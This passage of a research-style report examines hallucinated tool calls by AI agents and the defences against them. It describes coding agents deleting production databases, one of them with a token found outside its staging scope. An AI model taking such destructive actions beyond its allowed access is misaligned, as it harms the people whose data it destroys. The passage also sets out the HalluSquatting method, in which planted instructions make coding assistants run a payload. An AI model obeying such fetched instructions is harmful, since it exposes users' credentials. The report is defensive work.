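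To look for a mechanism, Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal representations before and after the mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers. This suggests that the training disturbed what the model had learned about tools. However, when they trained the model on tool use instead, its representations of tool requests and mathematics problems shifted by similar amounts, even though hallucination rose sharply. They also tried to tell correct from hallucinated responses using the model's late layers, but the best results were only about 14 percentage points better than chance. They acknowledge that this is not a complete causal account.

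### What the remedies cost

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained to reason about tools. In one, they added a sentence to the system prompt forbidding the use of tools not explicitly provided, which lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

The other remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the tool was missing, the preferred response was to admit this and the rejected one was to make up a result. When the tool was available, the preferred response was to use it and the rejected one was to refuse, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. The no-tool rate fell to 55.8% and the distractor rate from 100% to 71.4%. But the score on the tool-use task also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, and the model still hallucinated more than it had before any of this training.

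Yin and colleagues conclude that reliability and capability trade off against each other. They tested only two remedies on one small model, which is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they did not try rewarding the model for declining during the original training.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that this missing reward is the root cause. The mathematics training rewarded a response only if it contained the correct number, so admitting ignorance earned nothing. The model learned to always produce an answer, and it did the same with requests for tools it didn't have. This resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks encourage guessing. Ravikumar also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found across 20 datasets that reasoning training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining questions they should not answer.

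If Ravikumar is right, the rewards cause the problem and developers could correct them without giving up reasoning. Training without written reasoning used the same rewards and raised hallucination much less, which counts against this view. But that model also learned much less from its rewards, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would train two copies of a model to reason, reward only one of them for declining when a tool is missing, and compare their hallucination rates once they were equally good at the task.

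### Evidence against a general effect

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set a stricter standard for claims of this kind. To show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability, a study must change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and find both a gain and a loss larger than margins chosen in advance:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F,

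where ΔR is the change in reasoning ability, ΔF is the change in factual reliability, and the two δ values are the smallest differences that matter. Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources and found none that met the standard. Many studies compare finished models that differ in their training data and rewards as well as in reasoning. In one comparison of 12 systems, those that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning became more accurate on factual questions, while most of the others became less so.

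Yu and colleagues challenge Yin and colleagues only indirectly. They cite the paper as evidence of faulty actions but do not assess it as a test of factual reliability, and they stress that a failure to meet the standard leaves the question open. Still, their criticism clearly applies to the comparison of DeepSeek V3 with R1, which are separately trained models. It applies less to Qwen3, where a user can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. The increases for Qwen3 were mostly smaller.

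Two benchmarks from 2026 found little sign that more reasoning increases hallucination, which is some evidence against reasoning itself being the cause. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than others overall. But letting them reason more did not raise the rate, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did better at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one.

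*HalluWorld* (2026) includes tests of more capable models in a simulated grid world, where the correct answer is always known. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning off and with reasoning at its highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% to 8.1%, but on questions about cause and effect it rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

Neither benchmark tests tool calls, so their results do not refute Yin and colleagues, but they do make it less likely that reasoning inevitably increases every kind of hallucination. How developers train a model to reason may matter more than how much it reasons on a particular task.

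More capable models did better on SimpleToolHalluBench, and Kimi K2 with reasoning hallucinated far less than Qwen2.5-7B without it. But Ronacher's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 showed that a newer model is not always more reliable. Developers who switch to a newer model should therefore repeat any tool-call tests, including cases where the right tool is missing.

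## Attackers who register the names that models invent

A package name that a model invents becomes dangerous once an attacker registers it. *Squatting* means registering a name in advance so that people or programs that use it by mistake reach the registrant. Squatters traditionally relied on human slips, such as mistyped web addresses, but *slopsquatting* exploits names that language models invent. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the word to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation ("slop" is slang for low-quality AI output).

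The value of such a name to an attacker depends on how often models repeat it. Suppose users make *n* similar requests, the model answers with a particular invented name with probability *p*, and the user or agent installs it unchecked with probability *c*. Whoever holds the name can then expect

n × p × c

installations. With 100,000 requests, a *p* of 1% and a *c* of one half, that makes 500. Now suppose the model still errs in 1% of its answers but invents a different name each time. Each name then has a *p* of 1 in 100,000 and brings half an installation on average. The model is equally inaccurate in both cases, but only the first is worth attacking.

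### How often models invent packages

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first comprehensive measurement of how often models invent packages, which began in early 2024. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and checked the recommended packages against the lists of the two largest package registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Of the recommended packages, 19.7% did not exist, and the invented ones had 205,474 different names.

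On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. The overall rate of nearly one in five is close to the open-weight rate because open-weight models made most of the recommendations. It is therefore a poor estimate for ChatGPT and similar products, but *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) still applies it to AI in general.

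Spracklen and colleagues also reran some of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each, and 43% of the retested names appeared in all ten runs. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) points out that an attacker can therefore predict what a model will suggest. But real users word their requests differently, and the experiment did not test whether a reworded prompt produces the same name.

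Churilov (2026) put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, once each, and obtained 199,840 answers for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. In this version, a name counts as absent only if two different lookups in the live registry failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Names that someone registered after the model had produced them also count as invented.

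| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer because it declined almost a third of the prompts or returned no usable code. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, is no worse than the others. The best rate is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the 2024 measurement, so the leading models have improved little on this test in two years. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have seen them in training.

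The models had no web search or other tools, and access to them could lower the rate in practice. Small models remain much less reliable. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, had an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python.

Churilov did not repeat prompts, so 2026 has no figure directly comparable to the 43%. The best evidence of repetition is that all five models invented the same 104 names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov found, but 42% of the mentions of invented names, by the paper's counts. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same errors from the same public texts, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name.

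So a single registration could reach users of models from four companies. An attacker could not register all 104 names, though. Four belong to a part of npm that an organisation controls, and PyPI refuses certain names. When PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier list with over 100 Python names, it found that 41 were open to registration.

The earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1% and 127 shared names. They relied on registry lists from 2025, so packages published later counted as inventions. Their method also failed to distinguish the names used to install packages from the names used in code. Python programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but their code calls it `sklearn`, which the method could treat as a nonexistent package. Correcting these and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The figure of 127 did not match Churilov's own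 data, which gave 139. Churilov also withdrew an explanation for Haiku's good result that wrongly assumed Haiku had used extended reasoning.

### Whether anyone registers the names

Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, one day after Churilov sent it confidentially to PyPI and the security company Socket. It stayed public until November, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts squatters. By then, people had registered one of the 104 exposed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the main comparison could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

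One of the 25 registrations carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so more of them may have carried malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so a registration alone does not show why it was made. At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries took down.

The best-known registrations were harmless. In an early demonstration, the researcher Bar Lanyado found that models recommended a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`, so he registered the name himself. The package had more than 30,000 downloads within three months. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* notes that anyone else could have used the same name to steal passwords. Fewer people would have been affected than there were downloads, because automated systems may install the same package many times.

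A second case shows how an invented name can spread without any further error by a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the npm package `react-codeshift` to one change to a GitHub repository in October 2025, which added 47 *skills*, text files that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two told the agent to run `react-codeshift`. The name blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

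By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction. Nearly all were copies of the original, and none was a major project. DZone wrongly reports that the name spread after the registration.

New npm packages typically get 60 to 100 downloads on their first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen's package, which was empty and harmed nobody, continued to get one to four a day. Eriksen, whose employer Aikido sells protection against malicious packages, thinks these downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, but download counts do not identify who made the requests.

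Evidence of actual attacks is weaker than many accounts suggest. The npm package `unused-imports` was malicious, and its name resembles that of the genuine tool `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. In early February 2026 it still had 233 downloads a week. But npm had already placed it under a security hold, which replaces a package with a placeholder, so these downloads should no longer deliver the malware. Some of them may come from old documentation or other packages that depend on it. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) nevertheless presents this as an attack that keeps drawing victims. Aikido concedes that nobody can prove why the attackers chose the name.

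The same doubt applies to a larger campaign in August 2026, when attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. Loupia (2026) asserts in the headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. Plausible names would also deceive a hurried programmer, so the names alone do not show that the attackers relied on hallucinations. Establishing this would require evidence that models had suggested these names before the attackers registered them.

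### Repositories and agent skills

Agents also fetch resources other than packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., July 2026) describes an attack called *HalluSquatting*, which combines invented names with prompt injection. The attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and puts instructions there, without having to send the victim anything. An agent that fetches the resource reads the instructions and may carry them out with the user's permissions.

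Their first target was GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. A project's address contains both the owner's name and the project's name, but users often remember only the project's name. If a user asks an assistant to download a project by name, the model may have to supply the owner from memory. Spira and colleagues asked six models for the download command for ten popular projects from 2025 and five from 2013 to 2018, 100 times each. The models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers for the recent projects and 0.9% for the old ones.

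The likely reason is that the recent projects appeared after the models' training data ended. Newer models will know the projects of 2025 but not those that become popular after their own training, so the problem will probably move to other projects. Many of the wrong addresses were useless to an attacker because the owner's account already existed, but in 27% of answers about recent projects, the account did not exist and anyone could have created it.

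To test the whole attack, the researchers got approval from an ethics board and registered the wrong address that models most often gave for one popular project. They ran six coding assistants against it, 20 times each. The planted script, or *payload*, collected fake passwords from the test machine and sent them to the researchers.

Cursor, an AI code editor, fetched the planted project in 7 of 20 runs, or 35%. In 5 of those 7 runs, or 71%, it then executed the payload. The overall success rate is the product of the two:

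7/20 × 5/7 = 5/20 = 25%.

The results for all six assistants were as follows.

| Assistant and version | Model | Runs that fetched the project | Runs that executed the payload | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 2.4.22 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI 2.2.20 | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Windsurf 1.13.5 | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 65% |
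| Copilot Chat 0.36.2 | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline 3.66.0 | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 | 45% |

Twenty runs are enough to show that the attack can work but not to rank the products. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 47% for Cursor's 25% and about 43% to 82% for Windsurf's 65%. All the runs used the same project, and the assistants used different models, so the differences may have little to do with the assistants themselves. The figures apply only to the versions tested, and vendors update these tools often. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the planted files only after the user sent a harmless second message, such as a question about how to run the project.

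The second target was ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users run on their own computers, installs skills from it on request. Each skill has a displayed name and a separate identifier, and the assistant has to work out the identifier from the name. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91%), it chose an identifier that did not belong to any existing skill. The researchers had selected skills whose names were likely to cause this error, so the rate for an average skill is probably much lower.

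With Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw installed the planted skill and ran its payload in all ten runs, though with so few runs the true rate could still be about 72%. The researchers also measured the two stages separately for skills and multiplied the results, partly to avoid exposing other users to a malicious skill. With GPT-5.4 Codex, the payload that gives the attacker control of the computer worked in only four of ten runs, because the model inspected the scripts and sometimes refused to run them.

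The paper's title mentions a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but the researchers did not build one. They also did not measure how many people ask for projects in the vulnerable way or test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected a malicious upload. ClawHub replied that registering a name is not enough because it scans skills and blocks malicious ones. Spira and colleagues counter that other researchers have evaded such scans and found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

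Most of the companies that replied considered the matter out of scope. GitHub said it expects people to create projects under available names. Anthropic said its rules exclude hallucinations and that the assistants were other companies' products. Cursor compared the attack to a user asking the AI to download an untrusted project. The comparison is unconvincing because the user asked for a genuine project and the assistant chose the wrong address. Google passed the report to its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings.

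Under the three-condition test, the vulnerability is in the assistant, because an attacker can predict the address, the assistant acts on it with the user's permissions, and nothing independent checks it first. GitHub's reply is therefore reasonable for GitHub, but it leaves the problem with the assistants' makers, several of whom have declined to treat it as theirs.

### Invented web domains

*Phantom squatting* is the same attack using web addresses. The term comes from *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 article by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The company sells protection against malicious domains and advertises it in the article.

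The researchers tested two small, cheap models from 2025 with 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, designed to elicit invented addresses. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 37% did not lead anywhere and 0.6% led to sites that security services already listed as malicious. Given these models and prompts, the 37% figure is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would send an ordinary user to a nonexistent site.

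Unit 42 reports that about 250,000 invented domains were open to registration, but its own breakdown implies a much lower number. Only 10.8% of the dead addresses, or about 87,630, had an unregistered main domain. The rest were made-up pages or subdomains of domains that already had owners, and an outsider cannot register those. Since several addresses can share one domain, the number of domains open to registration should be at most about 87,630.

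The article describes six domains that attackers used. In five cases, the models had produced the domain 23 to 51 days before someone registered it. In one of these, an attacker set up a copy of a postal service's online marketplace to steal payment details. Unit 42 found traces of an AI coding assistant among the attacker's files and concluded that the attacker and its own system had arrived at the domain in the same way.

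The traces show only that the attacker used AI to help write the site. Criminals combined brand names with words such as "login" and "business" long before language models existed, and a model trained on the web will produce the same combinations. In the sixth case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. With tens of thousands of plausible domains on a watchlist, some would match new phishing sites by coincidence. Unit 42 had no comparison group of equally plausible domains that the models had not produced. It also did not show that any victim reached one of the six sites through a model's suggestion.

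The results still support a modest defensive use. If a model's guesses overlap with the domains that criminals choose, whatever the reason, a brand can monitor or buy some of those domains early.

### Why checking that a name exists fails

The most obvious defence, looking up each name in the registry before installing it, does not stop malware once an attacker has registered the name, because the lookup then succeeds. It blocks only unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway. Spracklen and colleagues call this an illusion of verification and add that attackers can back up a fake package with convincing documentation and a source repository.

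In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models with a detector that first checks whether a recommended package exists on PyPI, then judges existing packages by their *metadata*, the descriptive information in the registry. It flagged 179 recommendations as suspicious, and the lookup alone would have missed about half of them because the packages existed. Raj and Sahu did not inspect all of these packages, and some may be obscure but legitimate projects, so the result does not mean that half of the names belonged to attackers.

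Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that Raj and Sahu give as examples and found all four on PyPI. One belongs to a program for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012, which is unrelated to the PDF table extraction tool the user would want. The user gets the wrong software even though no attacker is involved. A registry lookup cannot show whether a package is the one the user needs. It may also reject correct code when a package's import name differs from its installation name, as in Churilov's earlier versions.

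The same weakness can affect training. One method of reducing hallucinations checks the registry to label names as real or invented. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method labels it as real and the model learns that it is correct. Churilov's results suggest that this is rare so far, since only about 1% of the invented names were registered in six months.

### Provenance, age and approval

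A package's metadata can help identify an attacker's package when checking that the package exists does not. Raj and Sahu's detector depends mainly on whether a package lists any maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. A simple rule based on these two facts worked as well as their machine-learning model. But an attacker could list a maintainer and link to GitHub, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against anyone who tried this.

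Stronger systems keep a hard-to-forge record of a package's *provenance*, meaning the source repository and build process it came from. This helps users who already know who should have published the package, but it doesn't help much with an invented name, because there is no rightful publisher to compare against. An attacker can publish malware from their own repository, and its provenance record will be accurate.

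The systems that establish provenance can also have flaws. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a weakness in npm's system for publishing packages directly from an approved repository. It exposed more than 1,500 packages with some 10 million downloads. An attacker could have abused these packages under their genuine names, which no check for hallucinated names would detect.

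An age limit rejects packages published too recently. A one-week limit would have blocked all of August's nearly 800 malicious packages for their first week, when scanners had a chance to find them. Churchill describes a programmer at Softjourn who stopped before installing a package that an agent had recommended, because its repository was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. The package reportedly contained malware, but there is no independent evidence for the story.

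An attacker can register a name and wait until the package passes the age limit. The limit should apply to each new version as well, or an attacker could publish a harmless package and add the malware later. The limit also delays legitimate new packages and urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to make exceptions. A package that passes the limit may still be unsuitable, as the table formatter from 2012 shows.

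Of the unpublished names that people registered in Churilov's study, half were taken more than 89 days after observation began. A list of safe or unclaimed names may therefore be out of date within months, so software should check names again at installation.

An *allowlist* permits only packages that someone has approved. If people review each entry, it blocks every invented name, including those that attackers have already registered, unless a reviewer has approved one by mistake. An allowlist copied from the registry's list of existing packages fails for the same reason as a lookup. A reviewed allowlist does not rely on the model's judgement, so it meets the standard of an independent check and is the strongest defence considered here for a company that uses a fairly stable set of packages.

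An allowlist requires someone to review new requests, and fake documentation can deceive the reviewer. It is also less practical for an agent meant to explore new software. Such an agent may need to run in a sandbox, where a mistake can do less damage.

### Searching before fetching

Models are less likely to invent package names when they receive relevant package information before answering. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this retrieval step lowered the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, the largest reduction of any method tested. Other methods, which changed only how the model chose its next token, lowered the rate less or even raised it.

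Web search made a larger difference in Spira and colleagues' tests of Cursor's command-line tool, in which they recorded 1,381 usable download commands.

| | Correct address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| The agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent chose when to search, so this was not a controlled experiment. It may have searched more often in easier cases. But the gap is so large that search must explain much of it, since the models had almost no other way to identify the owners of recent projects.

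Whether an agent searches depends on the model and the wording of the request. In separate runs on ten recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 searched 73% of the time and never gave a wrong address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 31% of the time and was wrong in every run without a search. On five projects, Sonnet gave the wrong address 79% of the time when plainly asked to download the project. Gemini 3 Flash did so 12% of the time, but 98% of the time when asked to print the command instead.

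Developers should therefore not leave the decision to the model. Spira and colleagues recommend changing the fetching tool so that it will not run until the agent has searched. This ensures that the agent searches, but not that it finds the right answer. One project shared its name with others, and models often chose the wrong one even after searching. On ClawHub, three skills with Chinese documentation did not appear among the first ten results for an English request. Search results can also contain an attacker's page, so searching protects against accidental errors more reliably than against deliberate deception.

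### Reserving names in advance

Defenders can also register invented names before attackers do, as Eriksen did with `react-codeshift`. The 2024 models alone invented over 200,000 names, but because models repeat names, blocking a small share of them can still help. If registries had blocked only the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study shared, they would have covered 42% of the invented mentions.

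Registries are better placed to do this than individual researchers. They can forbid a name without publishing an empty package, and PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names. They also have logs of failed requests, which show what people and agents are trying to install. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* suggests using these logs to identify likely targets. Some logged names will be private packages or typos, so a registry would need to sort the names before blocking any.

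Automatic rules against lookalike names would catch some of the rest. Of Churilov's 104 shared names, 54 differ by a single character from a registered package. Aikido's breakdown of invented names in general is less favourable, with 13% variants of a real spelling and 51% fabrications that resemble no real name.

Reservation has to continue indefinitely, because new models and new projects produce new names. It can also block a developer who wants a reserved name for a legitimate project. A list of names worth reserving is also useful to attackers, so Churilov no longer prints names that an outsider could register. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues that it was considering reserving high-risk names and requiring assistants to confirm a skill's identity before installing it.

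## Checks between a proposed tool call and its execution

Reserving a package name protects everyone who might request it by mistake, but most tool calls involve files, records and accounts that belong to one application, so that application has to check the calls itself. The harness is a natural place for these checks because it executes the calls. A call can still destroy a database after passing several kinds of check.

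### Whether the call is well formed

*Schema validation* compares a finished call with the tool's declared format and rejects it if, for example, a required field is missing. *Constrained decoding*, the technique behind Anthropic's strict mode, prevents such calls by blocking invalid tokens as the model writes. If P(t) is the model's probability for the next token *t*, and *A* is the set of tokens that could still lead to a valid call, the software replaces P(t) with

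P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(u) if t is in A, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in *A*. The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. It also hides how unlikely the valid tokens were to begin with. A model that has started a call without knowing the order number will still fill the field with something of the right shape. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing "unknown" as a value, which the harness then treats as a reason to ask the customer.

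Perfect enforcement of formats would have prevented few of the coding agents' errors in Shan and colleagues' survey, because only 12.7% of the 9,595 hallucinated calls broke a tool's format. The check is weaker still for a shell tool, whose schema may have a single field that accepts any command, so a command that deletes a database is as valid as one that lists files.

### Whether the things it names exist

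StateMirror, the detector that Shan and colleagues built, applies their formal definition of a hallucinated call before the call runs. It has four steps:

1. *Normalisation* puts shell commands and structured tool calls into a common form, together with the current folder and any Python code involved. If a command runs a script, StateMirror reads the script as well.
2. *Extraction* lists the conditions that the call presupposes. The line `from dvc import DVC` presupposes that a module called `dvc` exists and that it contains something called `DVC`.
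3. *Probing* checks each condition against the actual files and installed packages without changing them. In this example the module exists but has no `DVC` in it.
4. *Reporting* produces a warning that names the false condition, which the harness can pass to the model.

StateMirror does not use a language model. If it can't settle whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. All the actions had shown signs of failure, and human annotators had judged which were hallucinated.

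| | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| StateMirror flagged it | 1,011 | 64 |
| StateMirror did not flag it | 390 | 1,043 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged calls that really were hallucinated, here 1,011 / 1,075 = 0.940. *Recall* is the share of hallucinated calls that the detector flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low. The paper's summary gives only the precision and an F1 of 0.817, but these imply the recall:

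R = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.817 × 0.940 / (1.880 − 0.817) ≈ 0.72.

The table gives the same figure, 1,011 of 1,401. Most of the misses occurred because StateMirror did not identify all of a call's preconditions.

More than half of these calls were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every call would have had an F1 score of 0.72. The best of three language models that judged the same calls scored 0.604. The models had a condensed description of each project and could not look anything up, so their poor results mainly show how much a detector gains from access to the files. StateMirror's median delay was 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 14 seconds or more for the models.

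When Shan and colleagues ran StateMirror alongside a working agent, it gave 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, and 46 of the flagged calls then failed. The test results alone would suggest lower precision in ordinary use, where most calls are sound. StateMirror wrongly flagged 5.8% of the non-hallucinated calls in the test. At that rate, and with 7.9% of calls hallucinated as in the survey, about half of its warnings would be false. But the non-hallucinated calls in the test had failed for other reasons, which makes them harder to classify than typical calls.

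They also measured what an agent gains when StateMirror blocks calls. They took 79 runs with a flagged call, replayed each run up to that call, and let the agent continue with blocking switched on. Compared with runs in which StateMirror only recorded its warnings, the average time fell 15.8%, from 739 to 623 seconds, and token use fell 11.8%. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without blocking, so the ordinary error messages were evidently enough for it to solve as many.

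This limits StateMirror's value for security, because most of the calls it blocks would have failed anyway. It offers much less protection against calls that succeed, including those that use a name an attacker has registered.

### Signs of error inside the model

Healy and colleagues use the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a tool call is hallucinated. The model's final layer produces a vector for each token of the call. Their detector joins the vector at the start of the function name, the average over the arguments and the vector at the closing bracket into one long vector. A small neural network then computes the probability from it. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the harness can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again. The check adds very little delay because the model computes the token vectors anyway.

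To get training examples, the researchers removed tool calls from recorded conversations and had the model write them again. They labelled a new call as hallucinated if its function or arguments differed from the original. The classifier can therefore learn to recognise wrong arguments, including those that refer to something real, which StateMirror can't detect. Some differences may be harmless, though, since two different calls can serve the same purpose.

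The table compares the classifier with two simple alternatives. One approves every call, and the other has the model answer three times and flags the call if the answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy of classifier | Accuracy of approving every call | Hallucinated calls caught by classifier | Hallucinated calls caught by asking three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
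| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

On Qwen-7B, the classifier was less accurate than approving every call. Asking the model three times was about 94% accurate on all three models, but it requires extra model runs. Healy and colleagues write that their method has higher recall than asking three times on every model. However, they use the classifier's average recall over correct and hallucinated calls. For hallucinated calls alone, the classifier's recall was higher only on Qwen-7B. The results for two of the models cover all 2,411 examples, although the researchers had set aside only a fifth for testing, so they may include examples the classifier was trained on.

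The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, so only the model's provider or a developer who runs an open-weight model can use it. An application that reaches Claude or GPT over the internet receives only text. Each model also needs its own classifier. StateMirror works with any model, but it needs code written for each kind of tool and access to the environment.

### Two databases lost without an attacker

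PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database on 24 April 2026. The agent was working in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume belonged to *production*, the live system with customers' data.

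Railway's write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted the volume immediately, whereas its website would have waited 48 hours before deleting it.

The two accounts differ on permissions. Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but the token creation process did not make this option obvious. Crane was also writing before Railway recovered the data, when PocketOS was relying on a three-month-old backup. Railway later restored everything, as Tom's Hardware also reported. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) retells Crane's story but does not mention the recovery.

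Crane is the only source for what the agent was doing and why it deleted the volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a similar loss on 28 July 2026. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and repair its structure on its own.

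The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a *shadow database*, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of structural changes. The agent gave it the address of the production database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and recreated 20 of them empty. It could not recreate the other two because the saved history was out of date. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

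Prisma's *About the shadow database* confirms that the software resets a shadow database supplied in this way, and warns against using the main database's address. That makes the mechanism credible, but the developer is the only source for what the agent did. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, describes what appears to be the same incident, but relies on social media posts and so does not corroborate the story independently. People can make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway customer describes running the same command with a production address.

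### Why a wrong argument passes

In both incidents, the command was well formed and named a real resource, and the credentials allowed the operation. Improving these three checks would not have helped unless the permissions had also changed.

To see why, suppose an account contains a staging volume *s* and a production volume *p*. The harness asks whether the identifier has the right format, whether the volume exists, and whether the token may delete it. The answers are yes for both volumes, so any rule that depends only on these answers must treat them alike:

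check(delete s) = check(delete p).

To block the deletion of volume *p* but allow the deletion of volume *s*, the harness needs another fact that distinguishes them, such as which one holds live data or which one the user meant.

The same problem can arise in the online shop. Suppose a customer has two orders, one lost and one delivered, and the model requests a refund for the delivered one. The order number is valid, the order exists and it belongs to the customer. The refund function can still catch the error by checking the courier's record, because the shop refunds only lost parcels. If both parcels were lost and the customer wanted a refund for just one, this check would not catch a request for the wrong one.

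A shadow database must never be the production database, so in the Supabase case, code could have compared the two addresses and refused to proceed if they matched. This check would not be foolproof, because one database can have several addresses. A safer rule would let Prisma wipe only databases that someone had marked as disposable.

Prisma 8, the version that Madden's post promotes, has no shadow database. It stores a marker in each database to record the version of that database's structure. Each planned change is tied to a starting version and will not run on a database with a different marker. This would stop many changes aimed at the wrong database, but not if staging and production were at the same version.

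### Whether the agent should have the permission

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. In the example, a token limited to staging can delete volume *s* but not volume *p*.

PocketOS's agent was supposed to work only in staging, but it found a more powerful token on the same computer. Limits on an agent's access therefore have to cover every credential it can reach, including those nobody meant it to use. One remedy is to run the agent on a machine or in an account that holds no production credentials.

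Limiting the token to one environment might not have been enough, either. Crane had created it to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live site, the token needed some access to production, and a token for the production environment could presumably have deleted the volume too. A safe token would have allowed changes to domains but not deletions. Of the four kinds of access that Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps has permissions described as granular.

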